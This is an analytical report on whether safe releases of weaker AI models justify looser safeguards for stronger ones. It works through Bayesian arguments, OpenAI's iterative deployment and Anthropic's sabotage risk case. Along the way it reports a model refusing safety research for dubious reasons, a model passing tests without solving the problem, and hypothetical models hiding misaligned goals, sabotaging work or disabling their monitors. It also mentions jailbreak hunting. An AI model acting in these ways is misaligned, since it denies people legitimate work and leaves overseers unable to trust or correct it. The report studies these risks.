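# Whether Incident-Free Releases of Weaker AI Models Justify Relaxing Caution for Stronger Ones

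## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, release general-purpose AI models in series, each usually more capable than the last. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models. For years, some researchers and some of the developers themselves have warned that an upcoming frontier model could do great harm. None has yet caused a catastrophe, and many people conclude that because developers released models 1 to n safely, model n+1 needs less care.

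The pattern goes back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 because it could write convincing fake news. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts that some researchers thought this a wise precaution and others scoffed. Seven years later Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the general public, and this time the company could point to thousands of vulnerabilities the model had found in operating systems and browsers. Anyone who remembered GPT-2 had some reason to dismiss the second warning, and the question here is how good that reason is.

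In this report, a safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model. Relaxing caution means removing or weakening a safeguard, or failing to strengthen it when a stronger model would call for more. An incident is an event in which a model causes or contributes to harm, or takes a seriously unauthorised action, whether or not anyone notices. A clean record is a history of releases with no known incident of the kind under discussion. Criminals already use AI models for fraud and blackmail, so a record can be clean only with respect to a particular harm.

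### Three versions of the inference

People often run together three different decisions that a clean record might support.

In the simplest case, the developer loosens the safeguards on an unchanged model. OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for users' mental health. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it would loosen those limits, writing that it could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases", according to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025). Anthropic made a comparable change in August 2026, two months after it launched its model Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that narrowing the block reduced the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests.

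Altman cited mitigations and new tools. Anthropic had rewritten the rules for its filter, consulted experts, retrained the filter and checked that it still caught harmful requests. Neither company based its case on an absence of incidents. A clean record alone would have been a poor argument, because the old safeguards were in place at the time and the record doesn't show how the model would have fared without them.

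A developer may instead release a slightly more capable model with the same safeguards. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 relies partly on the record of the previous model, Opus 4.5, which had been widely used without warning signs of harmful goals and closely resembled the new model in training and ability. Because that record comes from a different model, this inference (the continuity argument) needs the extra premise that the two are alike in the respects that matter.

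Most of the dispute concerns a third decision, to release a much stronger model without strengthening the safeguards. This can relax caution even though the developer removes nothing, because a filter that was adequate for a model with a student's grasp of virology may be inadequate for one that outperforms specialists. The issue came up in the debate on SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of the largest models, when some opponents pointed out that earlier worries about smaller models had come to nothing. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes and rejects that reasoning.

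OpenAI took the opposite course with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, adding new protections rather than relying on its years without a catastrophe. Astra was its first model to reach the level of hacking ability it labels "Critical", which roughly means that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stricter isolation, wider monitoring and an alignment test that the model had to pass before staff could use it.

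### How developers release a frontier model

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, a developer exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound over weeks or months. In post-training, the developer rewards the model for desirable answers and penalises undesirable ones. The developer then combines the model with other software, such as filters, web access and a chat window, to make a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes the model from the system. This distinction is useful here because several safeguards are outside the model.

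Before releasing a model, developers measure what it can do in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, and testers try to provoke it into misbehaving, a practice called red-teaming. Many companies have also published frameworks that link the test results to safety measures. These frameworks set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model first becomes able to cause a given harm, and attach a commitment to each. For example, a developer might commit to adding stronger security and monitoring if a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. The frameworks remain largely voluntary, and there are few outside checks on compliance.

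Release usually happens in steps. Anthropic uses its frontier models internally before it sells them. OpenAI planned to open Astra's most advanced hacking functions to a group of testers first. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards later or withdraw the model. A mistaken relaxation is much harder to undo if the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because it cannot recall them and users can easily remove the safeguards.

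Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, shows how the kinds of safeguard fit together. Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check requests and answers for signs of misuse. At launch, when a classifier flagged possible misuse, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company deliberately set the classifiers to catch many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this safety margin as much larger than in any earlier launch. The company also keeps business customers' traffic for 30 days so that staff can look for attacks spread over many requests. Finally, it restricted access to Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with the hacking safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders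 and infrastructure providers.

None of these measures is certain to stop a determined user. A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging requests to get past the safeguards, and a universal jailbreak opens up a whole class of harmful behaviour. In a bug bounty, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 and found none, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Developers therefore layer safeguards, hoping that an attack that gets through one will fail at the next. This hope is reasonable to the extent that the layers fail for different reasons.

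Layering also makes it hard to tell from outside whether caution has gone up or down. Anthropic judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model of this class, then began selling a public version less than three months later, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted. Someone who looks only at how many people have access will see a relaxation, and perhaps an admission that the first alarm was overdone. Anthropic said it had spent those months building the missing safeguards. If so, it replaced restricted access with other safeguards, and the release is no evidence that the model had needed less care all along.

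### Kinds of harm

Ordinary harms, such as a scam, a fabricated legal citation or a faulty piece of code, are limited in scale. Catastrophic harm means mass casualties or worse, or harm that is irreversible. Ordinary harms happen often enough for a developer to count them, change something and count again, though the counts are patchy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little systematic data on how common AI-assisted fraud and blackmail are. The count of catastrophes is zero, so a developer has nothing to compare before and after a change. A fall in the number of bad medical answers does not measure the risk of an epidemic.

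Cutting across this is the question of who does the harm. In misuse, a person wants to do damage and the model helps. In the other case the model itself acts against the wishes of the people in charge of it, perhaps because training has left it with goals they did not intend. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls this second case misaligned AI. (It adds a further category, societal disruption, which covers the ill effects of rapid change, such as social tension and rising inequality. Those seldom appear as incidents at all, so a record of incidents is the wrong place to look for them.)

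An incident-free record can have different causes depending on whether the harm would come from people misusing a model or from the model acting on its own. For an AI-assisted biological attack to happen, somebody must want to carry one out, get useful help from a model despite its safeguards, and then obtain materials and make them work. If no attack has occurred, any of these conditions may have been unmet, and a stronger model might change only one of them. For a model to do serious harm on its own, it needs a harmful tendency, the ability to act on it and an opportunity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence from before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control. If that judgment was right, those systems would not have escaped control whatever their tendencies were.

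Evidence that a model is safe from one kind of harm also doesn't show that it is safe from the other. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* covers harm that comes largely from the model's own actions and excludes cases in which people's harmful intentions play a central part. A reader could accept all of the report's conclusions and still think the same model would give too much help to someone planning a poisoning.

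### How far a clean record should change belief

Probability theory has a standard way to say how much an observation should move someone. Take two hypotheses, that a release is dangerous and that it is safe. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the first is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Bayes' rule then gives

odds of danger afterwards = odds of danger before × likelihood ratio.

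Suppose that someone gives the safe and dangerous hypotheses even odds, then learns that a release passed without incident. Under the safe hypothesis, this outcome was certain. If its probability under the dangerous hypothesis was 99%, the likelihood ratio is 0.99, and the probability of danger falls from 50% to 49.7%. If its probability under the dangerous hypothesis was only 20%, the ratio is 0.2, and the probability of danger falls to 16.7%. The same observation lowers the probability more in the second case because it would have been more surprising if the danger were real.

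| Chance of no known incident if the release is dangerous | Probability of danger afterwards, starting from 50% | Probability of danger afterwards, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49.7% | 9.9% |
| 80% | 44.4% | 8.2% |
| 20% | 16.7% | 2.2% |

Repeated uneventful observations add up as evidence, but slowly when each one is weak. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* gives an example from the war in Ukraine. On one theory, each new type of Western weapon has a 2% chance of provoking Russia into using a tactical nuclear weapon; on a rival theory, it has no chance. After three deliveries without a nuclear strike, a person who began with even odds should still give the alarming theory a 48.5% probability. If the theory put the risk at 1% per step, it would take about 160 uneventful steps to shift belief as much as a single observation with a likelihood ratio of 0.2.

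The middle row of the table shows the effect of poor detection. Suppose a dangerous model would cause an incident 80% of the time. If people noticed every incident, one quiet release would be strong evidence that the model isn't dangerous. If they noticed only a quarter of incidents, the chance of a known incident would fall to 20% and the chance of a record that looks clean would rise to 80%, so a clean record would lose most of its value as reassurance.

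All of this concerns past releases. The argument needs a further step to apply to the next model, because the danger of model n and the danger of model n+1 are separate hypotheses. If the two are usually both true or both false, evidence about one is evidence about the other. But if the new model can do something no earlier one could, a clean record may substantially lower the probability that model n is dangerous while barely changing the probability that model n+1 is.

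### Where opinions divide

There are roughly three positions. The most optimistic is that a record of safe releases is good evidence about stronger models, because progress is gradual and each release teaches developers how to make the next one safe. OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment, releasing models in steps and learning from their use, rests on this view, although OpenAI itself calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. A more guarded position is that the record is evidence only about closely similar models. Anthropic takes this position in the *Sabotage Risk Report*, writing that its reasoning from past models "is not a fully general form of argument". The sceptical position, defended in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, is that safe releases are weak evidence about harms that begin at some unknown level of ability.

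Much of the disagreement is about the numbers in the likelihood ratio. People disagree about how probable a record without incidents would have been if the danger were real, which is a statistical question. They also disagree about whether the record is in fact free of incidents, which depends on what happened in 2026 and who was looking. They disagree about whether stronger models differ from weaker ones in degree or in kind, and therefore about whether evidence from older models applies to new ones at all. Because developers must decide before these questions are settled, people also disagree about what a developer should have to show, beyond the passage of time, before it loosens a safeguard.

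## The case for learning from deployment

The best-known statement of the optimistic position is OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025. In it, OpenAI explains why it changed its mind about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. The company used to expect a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

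### Continuous and discontinuous worlds

The two expectations call for different kinds of caution. In what OpenAI calls a discontinuous world, developers learn little about AGI from the systems that come before it. The most they can do is practise handling weak models as if they were dangerous, so that they have the right habits when a dangerous one arrives. OpenAI gives this as its reason for holding back GPT-2. In a continuous world, the current system is the best available evidence about the next one. A developer can release it, watch what people do with it, fix what goes wrong and apply the fixes to later systems. Holding a model back in this world has a safety risk of its own, because the developer builds the next one knowing less.

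This view leads easily to relaxing caution. OpenAI describes the old approach as "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Such caution makes sense mainly as practice for a sudden moment. If no such moment is coming, a developer should match its safeguards to what the present model can do, and anything beyond that is largely waste.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes the company's account of the GPT-2 release. He argued that OpenAI released the model in stages and shared lessons at each one, so the launch was already iterative deployment and was not based on a belief in sudden jumps (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He also feared that OpenAI's account would let a company keep releasing models unless it faced overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

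The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, defends the GPT-2 decision on similar grounds. Critics wanted the full model published at once, before anyone knew what people would do with it. Releasing it in stages let OpenAI test whether it was harmless while the company could still turn it off. The model proved harmless, but that doesn't make the staging a mistake.

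*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* criticizes OpenAI's use of the word "continuous". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, published the reply, which gives its author's own views. It points out that forecasters call AI progress continuous when new results fall on the trend they would have extrapolated from old ones. Such progress is predictable but can still be very fast. OpenAI itself expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s, and expects the transformation to start within a few years. The author thinks OpenAI cannot predict this and also present the transition as gradual and manageable.

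OpenAI did not say how long the transformation would take once it had started, so its two statements don't strictly contradict each other. But the objection shows that the argument is missing a premise. Iterative deployment works only if each step is small relative to how fast developers and institutions learn, and a smooth trend doesn't guarantee that. Suppose that some dangerous ability doubles steadily every four months, and that a developer needs a year to find out how people misuse a model and respond. By the time it has responded, its newest model has eight times the ability of the one it studied.

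Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often with minor changes between them. He was not convinced that OpenAI's successive systems would differ so little. OpenAI's own caveat that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive applies to changes in training method as well as gains in strength. The company was making such a change when it wrote this. It had begun to build models that reason at length before they answer, which it called a new paradigm, and it wanted to learn how to make them safe by watching people use them.

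### What use reveals that tests miss

The best evidence for iterative deployment comes from OpenAI's early experience with GPT-3. In June 2020 the company began letting outside developers build products on the model. Its staff had worried most about influence operations, in which a government or political group floods the internet with misleading text, and had designed their rules and monitoring largely around risks of that sort. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (Brundage et al., 2022) reports that over the next two years the company detected and stopped hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse the model for a much wider range of purposes, including promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. Staff also found that the standard academic test sets often didn't reflect the misuse they saw, so they built their own tests and filters.

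Deployment also showed that one safeguard addressed the wrong risk. Because earlier influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles by hand, OpenAI limited the length of text GPT-3 could produce. It then ran a pilot study of longer outputs and found that the limit had little effect on how often users broke its rules. Staff came to think that short posts, which can amplify misleading content written by someone else, might be the greater risk. OpenAI also ended the waiting list for access after becoming more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse.

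In these cases, experience did justify a looser safeguard, and it was more persuasive evidence than a quiet record would have been. OpenAI could judge the length limit because it had studied what happened when users could generate longer text, and it could judge its monitoring because there was plenty of misuse to catch. The record of those two years was so informative largely because it was far from clean. OpenAI would have learned much less this way about a harm that nobody had yet attempted.

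Deployment can also reveal that a system is worse than its tests suggested. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in its maker's internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Anyone who argues that developers should learn from deployment must also accept results like this one as reasons for more caution.

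### Evidence that counts in both directions

Another argument for relaxing caution is about consistency. Almost everyone agrees that a serious incident should make developers more careful. If so, the absence of an incident has to count at least a little the other way. This follows from the rules of probability:

P(danger) = P(incident) × P(danger given an incident) + P(no incident) × P(danger given no incident).

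An observer's probability of danger before the release is the average of the two probabilities they might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If one of them is above the average, the other must be below it.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model would have a 20% chance of causing a visible incident in its first year, and a safe one would have a 2% chance of causing something that looks similar. If an incident occurs, the probability that the model is dangerous rises from 10% to about 53%. If the year passes without one, it falls to about 8.3%. A quiet year has to lower the estimate, but here it does so by less than two percentage points because the observer expected a quiet year anyway.

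A policy that tightens after every alarm and never loosens therefore cannot be tracking the evidence. Over time, developers would accumulate a safeguard for every past fear, including useless safeguards such as the limit on GPT-3's output. This is a good argument against treating existing safeguards as permanent, but it doesn't establish how much evidence should be enough to remove one. On that question, MIRI's author thinks OpenAI has things backwards.

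OpenAI says it treats safety as a science and learns from iterative deployment "rather than just theoretical principles". The MIRI author objects that this makes it sound as though the only evidence worth having comes from building the next model. Scientists also use well-supported theories to predict how an experiment would turn out, and if they predict that it would kill everyone, they have no duty to run it. The author compares OpenAI's appeal to uncertainty with advertisements from the tobacco industry in 1954 and Mobil in 1997, which stressed what scientists did not yet know about lung cancer and global warming.

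OpenAI's plan, the author continues, relies on an assumption of its own, that increasingly intelligent AI will help align AI that is more intelligent still. OpenAI acknowledges that this is "not yet proven". Nobody knows whether AI will be able to solve the alignment problem before it can cause a catastrophe. A company that proposes to build something it may be unable to control should therefore have to show that it is safe, rather than leaving critics to prove that it is dangerous.

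One can accept this and still accept the argument from consistency. A regulator that presumes a product is dangerous can still approve it, given enough evidence. The burden of proof determines how much evidence a developer needs before it relaxes a safeguard. If the burden is heavy, a year without incidents will rarely be enough, because it changes the estimate of risk only slightly. Tests in which skilled people try hard to make the model fail could be enough, because a dangerous model would be much less likely than a safe one to pass them.

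### Forecasts that failed

People who confidently predicted early harm should lose some credibility when it does not occur. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance that a model will cause a particular harm within a year, another gives 1%, and an observer starts out trusting them equally. If the year passes without the harm, the observer should shift to trusting them in a ratio of about 34 to 66. If the two make four such forecasts about unrelated harms and none occurs, the first should be left with about 6% of the observer's trust. A warning without a date or a probability loses little credibility in this way, though it deserved less trust to begin with.

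In a September 2025 guide to their views in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that many risks once widely predicted to be imminent, such as the use of AI to manipulate elections, had not materialised. They noted that other harms had surprised most observers, including some effects of AI companions and of chatbots that flatter their users, among them the delusions that the press has called "AI psychosis". They concluded that the social effects of AI are hard to predict and that institutions should prepare to react quickly to unforeseen ones, which does not imply that people were wrong to worry.

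Narayanan and Kapoor also give the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In 2021 he wrote an essay about what AI would look like by 2026. They call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but his predictions about its effects on society were not even right in direction overall, as he conceded in a discussion with one of the two. This record is a reason to trust him less about what people will do with AI, but not about what the next model will be able to do. Many safeguards depend on forecasts of what models will be able to do.

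Optimists' predictions should be scored the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the evidence has already falsified some of their predictions in these two areas or soon will. If that is right, people who came to trust them because earlier warnings about AI had proved wrong should now trust them less.

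### What excessive caution costs

Safeguards interfere with harmless and useful work, and what Anthropic has published about Fable 5 gives a rough idea of how often. Anthropic launched the model with a block on nearly all biology questions, which affected people who wanted to interpret lab results, understand their symptoms or study for a course. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that asking "What is protein?" moved a user to a weaker model, although the same question soon went through normally. Diversions fell by 85% after Anthropic narrowed the filter, which implies that most of the biology questions diverted at launch were harmless by the company's own later standard.

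Professional scientists probably lost more, and the narrower filter did little to help them. Much biological research is dual-use, meaning the same knowledge serves both medicine and weapons. Anthropic cites captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. In August the company was still diverting requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and it acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It planned to give vetted researchers separate access to those abilities.

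Safeguards can also make a model harder to study. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Some testers withheld their private questions because of Anthropic's 30-day storage rule. These safeguards left outsiders knowing less about one of the most capable models on sale. For anyone who values deployment as a source of knowledge, that loss harms safety as well as convenience.

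Anthropic changed one restriction on Fable 5 within days because it was so unpopular. The company had planned to lower the quality of the model's answers, without telling the user, when a request seemed aimed at developing frontier language models. Researchers objected that they could no longer trust their measurements, and the critics included safety experts who usually side with the company. Anthropic made the restriction visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It also warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the filters. Understanding AI suspected that the real aim was to stop rivals from using Claude to build competing models. If so, the episode shows the harm done by protecting a business, and it would be unfair to count it against caution about catastrophes.

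The figures are a limited measure of the drawbacks of caution because they count how often a filter intervened, not how much users lost as a result. A person who asks about a symptom and gets an answer from a slightly weaker model has lost little, while a drug researcher may have lost a great deal. Anthropic says the alternative to the broad filter was holding back the whole model for weeks or months. If so, the crude safeguard gave everyone who wasn't asking about biology earlier access to the model's benefits. The company added the block because its assessments found that Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to develop a biological weapon. The 85% figure shows that a better filter was possible, but not that the model would have been safe with no filter.

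### Past alarms and resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan apply the argument about the downsides of caution to governments. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they accept that precaution is sometimes warranted. But they say precautionary rules need a stronger justification than other rules, because they restrict people to prevent harms that have not happened and may not happen as predicted. They require an even stronger justification when there is a less restrictive way to deal with the danger.

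Their evidence is a series of earlier alarms about information technology. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information on the internet. Congress passed a much narrower version. The federal government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Programs that search automatically for security flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders adopted them too, and had better access to their own systems than attackers did.

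Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that these transitions were painful. Computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. Societies recovered and improved their defences. This history is therefore good evidence about recoverable harms, but weaker evidence about a first attack that kills a very large number of people, where there may be no comparable chance to adapt.

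Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to rely on resilience, by which they mean a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Because a biological attacker needs more than information, governments can screen orders for synthetic biology products and track dangerous substances, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI. They doubt that restricting access to models is enough on its own, because other developers match the leading models within months.

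After a year of rapid AI progress, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call for a broad set of defences in which alignment is only one part, and say that resilience, currently the most neglected part, must become central. They agree that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, but they object to people who try to preserve the status quo for its own sake, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

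None of this depends on a run of uneventful releases. When some readers grew more sympathetic to the normal-technology view because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them, *AI as Normal Technology* replied that they might have misunderstood the view, and that a breakthrough the next day would be no reason to abandon it either. Narayanan and Kapoor expect abilities to keep improving. They expect the economic effects to be slow because organisations are slow to change, and the risks to depend on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new ability. They accept that their whole thesis could be wrong, and think this is more likely if AI begins to improve itself. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo and his colleagues reject much of the thesis, including the claim that people can keep AI under control without first aligning it.

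A developer could still use the argument to justify loosening its own safeguards because society is resilient. That would be premature on Kapoor and Narayanan's account, since they call the federal government's record on resilience underwhelming and expect AI-assisted hacking to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

### From learning to loosening

These arguments make a strong case for releasing models in a way that teaches developers something, and for changing safeguards when what they learn justifies it. But they support fewer safeguards on a stronger model only if what developers learn reduces the need for protection faster than the model's new abilities increase it. Experience with one model cannot establish this, because it provides little evidence of how much the next model's abilities will increase that need.

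Anthropic's practice in 2026 shows the effects of better knowledge and greater capability separately. When the company narrowed the biology filter on Fable 5, the model's abilities had stayed roughly the same but the company knew more, so it could block less without giving up much protection. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 improved on Opus 4.8 across the board, and Anthropic set their safeguards "in line with those capability gains" while working to reduce false alarms. What the company had learned made the filters more accurate, but the more capable models still needed stronger protection.

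OpenAI reasons similarly in the document that makes the case for continuity. It writes that more powerful systems "require additional safety measures" and that the best time to act is before a risk has fully materialised. It expects that some future models may be too risky to release in the usual way, in which case it might limit access to trusted users, or release something the AI has developed and keep the AI itself private.

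Learning from deployment also depends on some of the safeguards that a developer might be tempted to drop. OpenAI learned how people misused GPT-3 because it monitored their use, and it could act on what it found because the model ran on its own computers. Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for current models, on the condition that developers use it partly to find out when to stop. He would allow more aggressive releases when the developer keeps control of the model, since it then has better options if something goes wrong. If a developer stops monitoring or publishes the weights because of a good safety record, it loses much of its ability to notice new problems and respond to them.

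## The argument that similar models can be trusted alike

The continuity argument is a more modest use of past releases, in which one model's record counts as evidence about a close successor. Anthropic used this argument in its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 to help judge whether the model might do serious damage of its own accord, for example by distorting safety research results or planting hidden weaknesses in code. The company put the risk at "very low but not negligible".

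The argument is mainly about what Anthropic calls coherent misaligned goals. A model with such goals would pursue them across many situations and take opportunities to hide them. For instance, whenever it was doing important work, it might check whether it could disable the software that monitors it. Anthropic also considers context-dependent misalignment, in which a model takes on a dangerous goal in a few unusual situations but otherwise does nothing to advance or hide it. Anthropic regards its case against this second kind of misalignment as somewhat weaker.

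### The premises

Set out step by step, the argument is:

1. People used Anthropic's earlier models very widely, sometimes for work in which a lot was at stake.
2. If any of those models had coherent misaligned goals, someone would probably have seen warning signs.
3. Nobody has seen any.
4. Anthropic's way of training models therefore tends to produce models without such goals.
5. Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 in a similar way to Opus 4.5, and the new model is not dramatically more capable.
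6. Opus 4.6 therefore probably lacks such goals too.

Buyers reason similarly when they trust a factory's new batch because earlier batches were sound. That trust is misplaced if the factory has changed its machinery, or if nobody inspected the earlier batches closely enough to find a fault.

Anthropic's staff let Opus 4.5 write and run code on the company's research systems. Its alignment researchers and many independent ones spent substantial time looking for misaligned objectives in Opus 4.5 and similar models. They found no viable attempt at sabotage, and no evidence that the models would make one if they were modestly more capable. This is better evidence than the absence of a scandal, because people were trying to find the problem. Anthropic gave an unredacted copy of its report to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*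 (2026) found that the company had generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

Experience with Opus 4.5 also gave Anthropic some reason to trust its tests of Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 was bad at scheming subtly when testers tried to get it to scheme, and a slightly more capable model was unlikely to get through every test undetected. Anthropic had also seen no major change in how its models behaved between testing, internal use and public use. For example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 sometimes wrote code that passed a particular test without solving the underlying problem, and this had generally shown up both before and after release. If training tended to produce models that behaved well only when tested, Anthropic would have expected them to behave worse after release than in testing.

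Anthropic knew of one near exception. Its own testers missed that Opus 4.5 sometimes refused to help with safety research for dubious reasons, but the UK's AI Security Institute found the problem, and Anthropic learned of it before the public release. This is mildly reassuring about the testing system as a whole, but less so about what one company can find without outside help.

Continuity provides only a starting estimate. Anthropic combines it with an assessment of Opus 4.6 itself, which found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and an argument that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from it. The company says that none of these would be enough alone. But METR (2026) points out in its first review that the claim about what Anthropic's training tends to produce is one of four that count against sabotage "across the board", so an error in it would weaken the case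 against every form of sabotage.

### Whether anyone would have seen the signs

Anthropic concedes an exception to the premise about warning signs. A model with bad goals might judge the risk of detection too high, and so either not act on them or act only in ways that stayed unnoticed for many months after release. Good behaviour in important work would be poor evidence about such a model, since a harmless model would behave the same way.

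Suppose an observer initially gives a 10% probability that a model has coherent bad goals, with 9% for a careless version and 1% for a version that will hide them. The careless version has a 90% chance of revealing its goals in use, and the hiding version has none. If people then use the model widely and notice nothing, the probability of bad goals falls to about 2%, but the hiding version now accounts for slightly more than half of that, up from a tenth. Further use without incident would remove most of the remaining careless half but would not reduce the hiding half.

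Anthropic's answer is that a model that conceals its goals perfectly is very unlikely to appear without warning, because earlier models should try and fail, and somebody should catch one of them. The company thought it very unlikely that any model at or below the frontier of the time had skipped this stage. It was also somewhat reassured by limited interpretability work, in which researchers examine a model's internal activity instead of its behaviour. The answer is plausible if models improve gradually. It is less reassuring if the ability to conceal goals arrives in one large step, or if a model has learned from published research how earlier ones were caught.

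A model could also have bad goals that go unnoticed even if it isn't trying to hide them. In an outside review of Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Opus 4, METR (2025) objected that the model could in theory be doing a significant amount of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning (roughly, reasoning it does not write out), and that the tests Anthropic described might not have made this obvious. METR still thought this was unlikely, "based on experience with previous models" and because Opus 4 had limited capabilities. METR therefore relied partly on the continuity argument to fill a gap in the tests. That may have been reasonable in 2025, but it means METR's agreement was not a fully independent check on the argument.

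### Whether similar training gives similar goals

The argument also depends on small differences in training producing only small differences in goals. Anthropic's evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately train misaligned models to study them. Small changes to the company's usual training did not readily produce coherent or well-hidden bad goals. One model sometimes behaved unacceptably, but inconsistently across settings, as if it had a general tendency to misbehave rather than a plan. Models trained to lie about certain subjects usually admitted it when questioned. In another study, researchers used heavy-handed methods to give a model a hidden objective, and then had to train it further, and intensively, to stop it from readily confessing. If it takes this much work to create a model with coherent, well-hidden bad goals on purpose, a slight change between Opus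 4.5 and Opus 4.6 is unlikely to create one by accident.

Yet in the same report Anthropic warns that "alignment is very sensitive to the details of finetuning", the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. It wants a new audit for every newly fine-tuned model, unless the change is a small patch that uses less than 5% of the original fine-tuning computation and that the company has good reason to think harmless.

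Both statements can be true. Fine-tuning may easily change how a model acts in particular situations while very rarely giving it a goal that it pursues everywhere and conceals. But the experiments supporting the claim that such goals are rare mostly used models between Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were less capable and less coherent than Opus 4.6. Because those models were also worse at keeping secrets, the results are an imperfect guide to Opus 4.6.

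Two models with the same general design could also differ because someone tampered with the training data of one of them. Anthropic says it has measures against this but cannot definitively rule it out, even for a model that is no more capable than its predecessor and went through the same training process.

### When the argument lapses

The argument depends on similarity, so Anthropic does not offer it as a reason to trust all its future models. The company lists circumstances that would put the report in doubt unless it investigated further. These circumstances concern the whole case for Opus 4.6, and several of them effectively limit how different a later model may be. In the table below, reinforcement learning is the part of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing well, and an episode is one attempt.

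| Assumption | Change that would put it in doubt | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is gradual | At least five times as many reinforcement-learning episodes, or pre-training gains worth a fivefold increase in computation | The last covered model in more than trivial use |
| The alignment audit still works | A reasoning gain worth at least three months of early-2025 progress | Opus 4.6 |
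| Tests can detect an ability to deceive | Less than half the failure rate on any test of sabotage ability | Opus 4.6 |
| Safeguards outside the model still work | A score above 60% on SHADE-Arena, a test of carrying out a harmful side task unnoticed | Fixed limit |
| People can see what the model is doing | Fewer than 25 technical staff with meaningful visibility, where sabotage is possible | Fixed limit |

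The case would also need another look if a model passed an audit and then attempted some shocking and unexpected act of sabotage, or if a model did nearly all the work in some critical area of safety research and no expert reviewed that work closely enough to catch serious problems. A new way of reasoning that took place largely outside readable text would be another reason to revisit the case, if the resulting model performed at least about as well as Opus 4.6.

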